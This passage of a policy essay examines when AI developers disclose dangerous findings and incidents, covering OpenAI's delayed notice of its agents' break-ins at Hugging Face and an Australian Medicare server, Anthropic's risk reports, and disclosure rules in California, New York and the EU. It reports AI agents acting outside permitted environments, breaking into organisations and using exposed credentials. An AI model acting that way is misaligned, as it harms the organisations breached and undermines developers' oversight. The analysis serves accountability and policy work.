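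Outsiders find it harder to check a developer's account of its own conduct. OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The alerts that staff failed to follow up in May and June fall outside those dates, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a broader review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

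The Medicare case has the fullest public record of who knew what and when, but neither OpenAI nor the government volunteered it. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and the minister released almost 100 pages on 23 November. Without them, it would have been much harder to establish that the email went unread for a day and a half.

### Reasons for waiting

OpenAI says it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Kwon gave much the same reason to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The explanation has some merit, because the company was sifting through billions of runs, and some apparent break-ins must have turned out to be harmless visits to public pages. Early statements also tend to need correcting. For example, Albanese at first said three other health-related websites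 might have been affected, and Marles then said the agents' contact with them appeared normal.

False alarms also waste recipients' time. Services Australia's team needed several days to confirm a real flaw that came with a clear description, so a small clinic that received a vague message from an AI company might spend a week looking for an intruder who was never there. If developers sent hundreds of such messages, recipients would struggle with them, as open-source maintainers do with unchecked bug reports, and would start to ignore them.

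But OpenAI had already shown in July that it could give notice before it had all the facts. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and published the next day, saying it was sharing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened" (OpenAI, 2026). It added to the notice as it learned more, disclosing on 28 July, for example, that the agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia knew there was anything to look for. Quick notice is more important when a victim hasn't noticed an attack, since the victim is then less able to demand information.

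Kwon conceded to the committee that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, had called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He promised that OpenAI would now notify victims at once and work through the details with them. The week before the hearing, it had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. One case is limited evidence, but it suggests that most of the 83 days were avoidable. Kwon credited the improvement to monitoring that now raises an alarm while a test is still running,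 which helps OpenAI detect hacks sooner as well as report them sooner.

Unfixed flaws are a good reason to delay publication. If OpenAI had announced in August that anyone could run commands on a Medicare server, others would have tried it. That risk is no reason to delay privately notifying the server's operator, who can fix the flaw. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure has long separated private notice from publication. A victim may also want time before the news gets out. Officials in Canberra worried in September that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so earlier publication would not necessarily have pleased them.

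The developers have not publicly given fear of legal trouble as a reason for any of these delays, but it probably played some part. OpenAI's outside lawyers and CrowdStrike, which assisted them, were closely involved in its response to the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers can help a company meet its duties to victims, but they also tend to advise against admitting anything before the facts are clear. Australia's inquiry is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

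Prosecution could make developers more careful with their tests. It could also make them slower to disclose harm, since a company that finds an old break-in nobody else has noticed may escape punishment by keeping quiet. Courts could reduce that temptation by giving lighter sentences for prompt notice and heavier ones for late notice. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. Kwon said a legal standard would set "clear expectations" where the company had been trying to invent its own.

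## What developers have promised and what laws require

Quite a few standards already existed when OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the Australian committee that a legal standard would set clear expectations. Sixteen companies had signed a set of safety commitments in 2024, the largest developers had each written their own policy, and California and the European Union had passed binding rules on reporting. For each of these, a hospital or bank can ask what the developer has to disclose, when it has to do so (counting from internal use or from release), who receives the information, and what the developer may leave out.

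Who receives a developer's report often matters most. When it goes to a regulator, outsiders learn of the danger only if the regulator tells them, and several of these rules keep such reports confidential.

### From Seoul to the companies' own frameworks

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in February 2025, to assess the risks of its models before release, and to tell the public how it was keeping these promises. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose exposure would do more harm than public good. They are supposed to share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments set no deadline for publishing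 a finding about a particular model.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish its test results with major releases, along with its reasons for releasing the model and, for a model at the High level or above, a description of the safeguards. It may shorten or redact these to protect intellectual property or safety. The promise applies only at release, so OpenAI's early warnings about biology, cybersecurity and Astra went further than that version required.

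Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, unlike OpenAI's publication promise, covers what happens if a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds and poses a serious risk that nobody has dealt with. In that case, Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities and may also inform other outside organisations. These could in principle include a hospital association, but the words "aims" and "may" leave the decision to Google.

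Google also provided the best-known example of a late report. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April, giving outsiders a lead time of minus 22 days. Google argued that the release was experimental and that a card was due only when the model became generally available, although the public was already using it. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The delay mattered because security teams could have used Google's findings to prepare. In a fuller technical report, published later still, Google said the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and judged it possible that a version released within months would reach the danger level itself.

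Google has since published its model cards more promptly. It released the card for Gemini 3 Pro on the same day as the model in November 2025, and published a separate report on the tests under its safety framework that month. But publishing a card on release day still gives outside organisations no time to prepare before the model is on sale.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to report on some unreleased models. The promise came with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced an earlier commitment to pause development if the company could not make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first, mainly because of the lost commitment. They became more positive on closer reading, partly because no other leading developer explained in a structured way why it was going ahead with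 its models, including those used only internally.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the models' abilities and behaviour, the precautions in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It describes the situation on a *coverage date*, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It must cover every model publicly available on that date, but only some of those used internally.

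Anthropic has to include an internal model in a report if it has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The only risks that count are *misalignment* in high-stakes settings, meaning that a model with access to important systems might pursue aims its developer did not intend, and the automation of AI research. An internal model that had improved only at designing pathogens or breaking into software would not have to appear unless Anthropic thought this made misalignment or automated research more dangerous.

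Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model significantly exceeds all previously analysed models on these two risks. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when staff begin using the model, so a later determination delays the deadline. For example, if staff begin using a model on 1 March and the company makes the determination on 15 April, the analysis is due by 15 May, 75 days after internal use began.

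Anthropic's policy lets it redact a report for reasons including complying with the law, protecting intellectual property or privacy, and keeping dangerous information from the public. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief justification. Even before then, the February report's table of contents showed that Anthropic had removed one whole appendix. Hiding something important is harder because at least 200 employees receive the complete text and the policy bars contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

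In one passage of its policy, Anthropic comes close to promising to help outsiders prepare. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, recommend ways to detect and respond to them, and share this work with policymakers. A health ministry could use it, but Anthropic sets no date and does not promise that hospitals or DNA companies will see any of it.

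### Did Mythos Preview belong in the February report?

Anthropic's staff got their first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the same day that version 3.0 of the policy took effect and the first risk report came out. The report did not cover the model. In April, readers who noticed the shared date asked whether it should have.

At the time, a report had to cover internal models that Anthropic determined could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Mythos Preview arguably qualified, given the progress that had prompted the 24-hour review. Anthropic later described the results as a "striking leap" over earlier models.

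However, the rule depended on what Anthropic had determined, and in February the company had not yet run many of the tests it needed to decide. It is also unclear whether staff got the model before or after the report came out that day. The omission therefore probably complied with the wording of the rule. Even so, the February report gave readers information about the company's most capable model that was out of date on the day it was published.

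A February report could have covered Mythos Preview in full, as the policy required, without discussing the danger that most concerned banks and hospitals. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the policy removed references to cyber operations, which the previous version had listed as an ability under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks after the change, the company withheld Mythos Preview from sale because of its skill at attacking software.

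Anthropic has since changed the rules in ways that would affect a similar case. In May, version 3.3 refined the approach to analyses between reports, according to the version history (Anthropic, 2026). If the present 30-day limit had applied and Anthropic had made its determination on 24 February, it would have had to publish by 26 March, 12 days earlier than it did. Outsiders would then have had 28 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, instead of 16.

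The July change, by contrast, clearly allows Anthropic to leave out a model that enters internal use on the day a report is published, unless the report's coverage date is that same day. The company says a coverage date lets it be more thorough because it no longer has to include last-minute developments. This makes the 30-day limit much more important to outsiders than the regular reports, because it is the only way they can be sure of learning about a model between reports.

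### The August report and "Model 2"

Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August, disclosing a model called Model 2 that it uses only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used the model heavily for coding, autonomous work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

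Model 2's lead depends on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found it only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of ability, which he equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but not by a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

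The report increased openness, since without it the public would probably not have known that Anthropic had a model stronger than the ones it sold. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet. But he found it odd that the company still left cyberattacks out of its main threats. A bank could learn from the report that Model 2 existed and that Anthropic had no plans to release it, but little that it could act on, because the core of the report dealt with misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons.

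Outsiders had to wait for a system card to learn about a model's ability to attack software. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the pair as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it had released. System cards normally come out with the model, so security teams tend to get the least notice of the findings most useful to them.

The August report's coverage date was 15 July, 30 days before publication and the earliest the policy allows. During those 30 days, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. On 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

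The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures. The policy allows a report to include information from after its coverage date but doesn't guarantee that this information is complete, so readers have to treat it as a partial account. Mowshowitz remarked that a month's delay, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, now seemed long.

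The report also disclosed a past gap in Anthropic's safeguards, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic introduced the safeguards in May 2025 to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but they did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. The public learned of this about four months after the gap closed. Anthropic's policy allows this delay because the company can generally report departures from its stated precautions in the next risk report. An organisation that relied on those safeguards when judging how urgently to prepare would have had an incomplete description of them for up to 15 months.

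### What outside reviewers can add

In risk reports, developers still assess themselves. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Its policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions also stop readers from judging the company's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for a review. Mowshowitz reports that it did not do so for the August edition and thinks it should next time.

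METR (2026), the outside research organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and published its findings on 8 May. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text as a result, so the review may also have improved the report.

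The review came late for outsiders trying to prepare, appearing 73 days after the report and a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Under the current policy, a reviewer in the full process receives the report within a week of the company's board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. The reviewer may publish criticism freely but must keep details such as a model's size and design confidential. This arrangement is better suited to checking the company's reasoning than to warning outsiders.

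Embedded evaluators might be able to warn outside organisations sooner. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. These evaluators could see a model like Mythos Preview during its first weeks of internal use. Whether a hospital would benefit depends on what the evaluators may say publicly and when. If every statement needs the developer's approval or has to wait for the system card, outside organisations get better evidence but no extra time to prepare. A useful agreement would let evaluators publish a short notice as soon as they concluded that outside organisations needed to prepare, and leave the technical details for later.

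Developers have also agreed to warn one another. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, several of which also make software that other organisations depend on. The agreement does not oblige them to pass the information on to customers, maintainers or the public. If Anthropic told Microsoft about a new way of attacking software, for example, Windows users might eventually get a patch but would not get the information itself.

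### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence: developers choose their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and public bodies get some power to check. The strictest duties fall on companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law creates three separate channels for information, only one of which goes directly to the public.

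A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it *deploys* a new model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

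The law allows a developer to publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, so it doesn't guarantee any lead time. Outsiders can still get some when a developer releases in stages. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model. Partners in a programme like Glasswing use the model on their own code, so giving them access probably counts as deployment. The report would then be due at the restricted release, and everyone else could read it before the model went on general sale. Outsiders got 63 days between the Mythos Preview card and Fable 5 this way, though the law may or may not have been why Anthropic published in April.

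SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight or has escaped its developer's or user's control. A criminal who used a model to find a series of flaws and directed each attack himself might cause enormous damage without meeting the definition. A developer could therefore comply with the law and still leave out the finding a hospital most needs, although the large developers have so far reported on hacking anyway.

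The second channel covers models that developers use internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the state, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from these models. Officials might therefore learn about a model like Model 2 before the public does. The state's public-records law does not apply to these summaries, so a hospital in Sacramento cannot use that law to obtain them.

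The third channel is for incidents. A developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical incidents include deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls in a way that shows the catastrophic risk has grown. Members of the public can report incidents too. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without details of individual cases. The summary may help lawmakers see a trend, but it will come far too late for a company that needs to search its logs.

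Many of the break-ins of 2026 would probably fall outside this definition, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Singer and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and still has to decide how to sort it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI was spending at least that much every two days on its search for past break-ins.

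New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely, but they set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has a practical way to warn them, though the developer's own duty ends with the report. California's law also inspired a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315.

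### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by a threshold of computing power used in training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. The Commission may therefore learn of a model while the developer is still training it. The notice covers the model's existence and size but not its dangers, and the developer need not publish it.

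The Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The details are in a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta declined.

A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the European market. In some cases it can take up to 15 more working days if it supplies an interim version at once. The AI Office receives the text without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The signatory must publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

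The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. It must then send updates while the problem continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office can pass the information on, but the Code does not require the signatory to notify the victim.

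OpenAI had recorded its break-in at Medicare by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. If all three sets of rules had been in force and had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 15 August, the AI Office by 17 August and California by 27 August. The last of these deadlines was two weeks before OpenAI told Australia, but none of the rules would have required it to notify the agency whose server was open to anyone.

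### Thirty days for the US government

The US federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the testing framework by the start of August and still had not published it in September.

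Developers take part in the testing voluntarily, and neither they nor the government has to release the results or even confirm that a test took place. The public knows about the review of Astra because Altman chose to mention that OpenAI had submitted it. He called the process "productive".

Thirty days is less than half the 63-day average for repairing a known flaw, but slightly more than the 27 days' notice the public got for Astra. If OpenAI gave the government the full 30 days, officials were only three days ahead of the public. A developer can evidently publish a general warning almost as early as it gives officials access, though few have.

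The arrangement could still help outsiders indirectly. An agency that tested a model in the first week could tell hospitals and power companies to speed up their preparations, without naming the model or explaining the test. Nothing published about the framework commits the agency to doing this. Outsiders also can't take silence as a sign that a model is safe, because they don't know whether officials tested it, what they looked for, or what result would have worried them.

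### How much secrecy is justified

Some secrecy in these arrangements is easy to defend. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers could see which abilities officials were not testing for. Companies that share a model voluntarily might stop if an unfinished result could appear in a newspaper and affect their share price. Early results can also be wrong. The case for secrecy also applies to the AI Office and California's emergency office, since developers are likely to write more frankly to offices that will not publish what they say.

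Developers can also be less frank when reporting a finding has heavy consequences. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive precautions or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. A law requiring developers to publish every worrying result immediately might similarly lead them to run fewer tests or describe the results more vaguely.

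The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, has urged the White House to publish its framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The White House did not respond to the network's repeated requests for comment. Harper's point is about accountability, but secrecy also makes it harder for outside organisations to prepare. At present, a bank has to prepare as if nobody had tested for attacks on financial networks. If it knew that officials tested for them and that a developer had taken part, it could give some weight to the absence of a warning.

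The White House has strong reasons for withholding test questions, details of unpatched flaws and preliminary results, but weak ones for withholding the general standard a model has to meet. Its reasons for withholding the fact that a test took place are weaker still, because that information would not help an attacker. The government could publish the standard and confirm that tests took place now, while keeping the confidentiality that makes companies willing to take part.

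After Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins, US Representative Greg Casar asked the company how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, and whether it had told the government, the affected parties or the public. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered this question or released the logs he had requested. A company does not have to answer a letter from one member of Congress. It may have good reason to withhold logs that show how to enter a victim's systems, but releasing the number of incidents would not expose anyone.

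### What OpenAI wants governments to require

OpenAI has called for binding rules. On 21 October it published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a plan for protecting organisations against AI-assisted attacks. OpenAI thinks defenders have a temporary advantage, which it calls the "defender's window", that will last only until advanced attacking abilities become widely available. This is similar to lead time, but it applies to society as a whole and has no dates.

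OpenAI's plan would have governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for investment in cyber defence and for stronger public institutions that can test models before release. The plan draws partly on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

These measures could prevent some attacks and incidents, and a duty to secure systems would give a reluctant hospital board a reason to pay for the work. The measures would be more useful alongside a duty to warn, because a hospital can hardly make good use of a temporary advantage unless someone tells it that the advantage exists and roughly when it will end. Developers know most about that. OpenAI describes the plan as a blueprint for governments, so it doesn't bind the company to publish its own findings earlier. Others have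 proposed a national body to receive findings and pass on warnings.

### Whether anyone has to warn outsiders

None of the rules described here requires a developer to warn the public about a dangerous ability a fixed time before release. California's law and the company frameworks mostly require publication at release, and the EU's Code requires even a public summary only under certain conditions. Anthropic's 30-day limit for internal models comes closest because it can lead to disclosure before release, but it is voluntary, covers only two kinds of risk and starts when Anthropic decides it should.

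The rules do even less for outsiders whom a model has already harmed. They set short deadlines for reporting incidents, but only to governments. A developer that tells the victim does so because another law or a contract requires it, or because it thinks it should. A hospital therefore can't count on hearing about either kind of danger in time unless the developer or a regulator does more than these rules require.

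| Promise or rule | What the developer discloses | When | To whom | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | its safety policy and how it applies it | policy by February 2025; no date for findings | the public; further details to trusted bodies | risky details, commercial secrets |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 (voluntary) | test results, reasons for release, safeguards | with major releases | the public | intellectual property, material that would reduce safety |
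| Google DeepMind's framework (voluntary) | a serious risk that nobody has dealt with | no fixed date | governments; possibly other organisations | confidential and sensitive information |
| Anthropic's risk reports (voluntary) | risks from public models and some internal ones | every 3 to 6 months, covering events up to a date at most 30 days earlier | the public | secrets, private data, dangerous or legally protected details |
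| Anthropic's analyses between reports (voluntary) | a significantly riskier internal model | within 30 days of Anthropic's determination | the public | no separate list |
| Frontier Model Forum (voluntary) | flaws, threats and worrying abilities | no public deadline | other members | not public |
| US executive order (voluntary) | access to the model | up to 30 days before release | the federal government | results and participation can stay secret |
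| California: transparency report | summary of catastrophic risk assessments | by deployment | the public | trade secrets, security-sensitive details |
| California: internal use | summary of catastrophic risk assessments | every 3 months, or another agreed schedule | Office of Emergency Services | exempt from public-records requests |
| California: critical incidents | the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in emergencies | exempt from public-records requests |
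| New York, from 2027: incidents | the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | Department of Financial Services | the public need not be told |
| EU Code: model report | full safety report | by market release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | from the AI Office, only what national security law protects |
| EU Code: serious incidents | the incident and the response | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | the public need not be told |

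## The case for publishing early and the case for publishing late

No rule requires developers to warn the public a fixed time before release, so each developer decides how early to publish. An early warning gives hospitals and banks more time to prepare, but it may also give attackers ideas, and it usually has less evidence behind it. Other fields faced this choice long before AI did and reached different answers. Security researchers usually publish the flaws they find eventually, while biologists and nuclear scientists withhold much more of what they find.

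### What attackers and defenders each gain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* for a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. But many dangerous facts also help people protect themselves, so a developer can't decide whether to publish a finding just by asking whether it could do harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose a test under which publication improves security if it adds more to defenders' ability to prevent harm than to attackers' ability to cause it. They set aside the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, so there may still be good reason to publish something that fails this test.

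How much attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they would have learned the information anyway and whether they can use it. Suppose a researcher publishes a way to break into hospital networks. A foreign intelligence service may already know it, and an unskilled teenager may not be able to follow the description. A criminal gang with a few good programmers gains the most, because it can use the method but could not have found it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". If the researcher also publishes a program that carries out the attack, the zone widens to include the teenager.

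Defenders gain little from publication if they already knew about the danger or can't do anything about it. They can usually fix software, since a maintainer can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates can deliver it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the shape of its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key, one building at a time. Defenders gain even less from publication in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

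Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what practice they would want their whole field to follow. They reject researchers' common defence that somebody else would soon publish the same thing.

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and a critic objected that security researchers often hold a flaw back for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted the comparison, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research is less likely to improve security than publishing software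 flaws. Their reasoning applies less well to a model like Mythos Preview, because it exploits weaknesses in software, which maintainers can repair.

### A warning, a flaw and a biological method

The test gives different answers for different safety findings.

| | Capability warning | Unpatched flaw | Method for making a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | knowledge of what the newest models can do | a way into machines that run the program | a method they can use for years |
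| Would they have learned it anyway? | usually, once the model goes on sale | perhaps, if they search the same code | only a few experts would |
| What defenders gain | time to update and separate their systems | a patch, but only the maintainer can write it | little, unless a vaccine or screening is feasible |
| What the test favours | publishing early, without the technique | telling the maintainer first | telling only people who can build a defence |

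Suppose a developer announces that its unreleased model can take over a small company's network. A criminal gang learns that such attacks are possible, but it can't carry them out without the model, and it would have found out on release day anyway. A hospital that would not otherwise have known can use the extra weeks to prepare. The case for publishing early is weaker if the developer also publishes the instructions that got the model to do it, because the gang could try them on a model it already has, while the hospital has little use for them.

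Telling the maintainer about an unpatched flaw provides nearly all the defensive value of disclosing it. The case for telling everyone is stronger if attackers are already using the flaw, because those attackers learn nothing new and users can at least disconnect their machines.

There may be no way to build a defence against a dangerous biological method. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that HIV still has no vaccine. A health agency that knows the danger has grown can improve disease surveillance without knowing the details of the method. The flaw in DNA screening was easier to deal with because a small group of companies could repair it.

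### Reasons to wait

A warning may tip off attackers even if it describes no technique. A gang that hears that a model has found flaws in every major browser might spend its money on searching browsers for flaws instead of sending more phishing emails. The gang would still need a capable model, so this harm is small while attackers can't get the best models, and it grows as similar models go on sale.

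Warnings can also prompt rivals to speed up their own work. After OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. A company that fears losing customers has stronger reasons to hurry than they did. But rivals will get the same news on release day anyway, so waiting until then only delays the effect.

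False alarms cost outside organisations money. Suppose a hospital would have to spend $50,000 to prepare, and doing so would prevent $1 million of damage if the predicted attacks came. Preparing is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 5% chance of being right, so a developer need not be certain before publishing a warning. If one warning in ten proved right, the hospital would spend $500,000 on ten rounds of preparation to avoid $1 million of damage, but an IT manager whose last nine requests turned out to be unnecessary might not get the money for the tenth. Developers can reduce this problem by recommending steps that are useful anyway, such as installing overdue updates, and by publicly withdrawing a warning when later tests contradict it.

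Developers can publish unfinished evidence if they say that it is uncertain. In its August warning about Astra, for example, OpenAI said what it feared and that it wasn't sure. A developer that waits for the final tests will make fewer mistakes, but it may publish too late for anyone to use its findings.

Developers also gain publicity from alarming claims, which are harder for outsiders to check when published early. This is a good reason for outside evaluators to examine the evidence before publication. It only weakly supports delay, because a company that wants attention can also exaggerate on release day.

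### Reasons not to wait

The main danger of publishing late is that attackers get the ability described in a finding before anyone else has prepared. Some of the best preparations take a long time. Bernardi and colleagues list spare capacity in critical infrastructure and plans for rapid repair among the ways to limit the damage from AI-assisted attacks. A water company can't build a backup control system in the few weeks between a typical warning and a release.

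A developer that keeps a finding private also has to keep it from leaking. Suppose each organisation that knows about the finding has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any given week. If 12 organisations know, the chance of at least one leak within 24 weeks is about 25%. If 200 know, it is over 99%. The real risk is unknown and differs between organisations, but sharing a finding privately with many defenders becomes hard to distinguish from publishing it, except that honest organisations outside the group learn of it last.

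Secrecy also leaves some organisations knowing less than others. A bank that receives a private briefing can ask questions and move staff to the problem, while other banks may not know there was a briefing to ask for. Security companies with early knowledge may sell protection against a danger that their customers can't assess.

The arguments for waiting are strongest for techniques and unpatched flaws, and much weaker for a short statement that a model has, or may soon have, a particular dangerous ability. A developer can therefore publish such a statement early and withhold the details.

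### Why software flaws get a deadline

Economists have studied the timing of disclosure most closely for software flaws. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets a protected period, during which a flaw stays private, and a software company that decides when to release the patch. The company usually takes longer than would be best for society, because it pays for the patch but bears only part of the damage to its users. The public body can get the company to release the patch sooner by shortening the protected period.

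A deadline can be better than both instant publication and permanent secrecy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company can repair a flaw in 30 days for $400,000, or in 90 days for $100,000. While the flaw is private, a few attackers find it independently and cost users $10,000 a day. Once it is public, attacks cost users $100,000 a day until the company releases a patch, which, for simplicity, everyone is assumed to install at once. The company bears a fifth of its users' losses through refunds and lost sales.

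| Policy | Time to patch | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| publish at once | 30 days | $0.4 million | $3.0 million | $3.4 million |
| publish after 30 days | 30 days | $0.4 million | $0.3 million | $0.7 million |
| never publish | 90 days | $0.1 million | $0.9 million | $1.0 million |

If nobody ever publishes, the company chooses the slow repair, which saves it $300,000 and adds only $120,000 to its share of users' losses. A 30-day deadline changes its choice, because 60 days of public attacks would cost it $1.2 million. Publishing at once also makes the company hurry, but users suffer heavily until the repair is ready.

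Arora and colleagues add two complications. The first is that more time does not always produce a better patch. The second is that the best deadline is shorter if some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature, but the earlier publication may harm users who can't. A bank with a security team could probably protect itself, while a small clinic probably could not.

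### What AI does to the deadline

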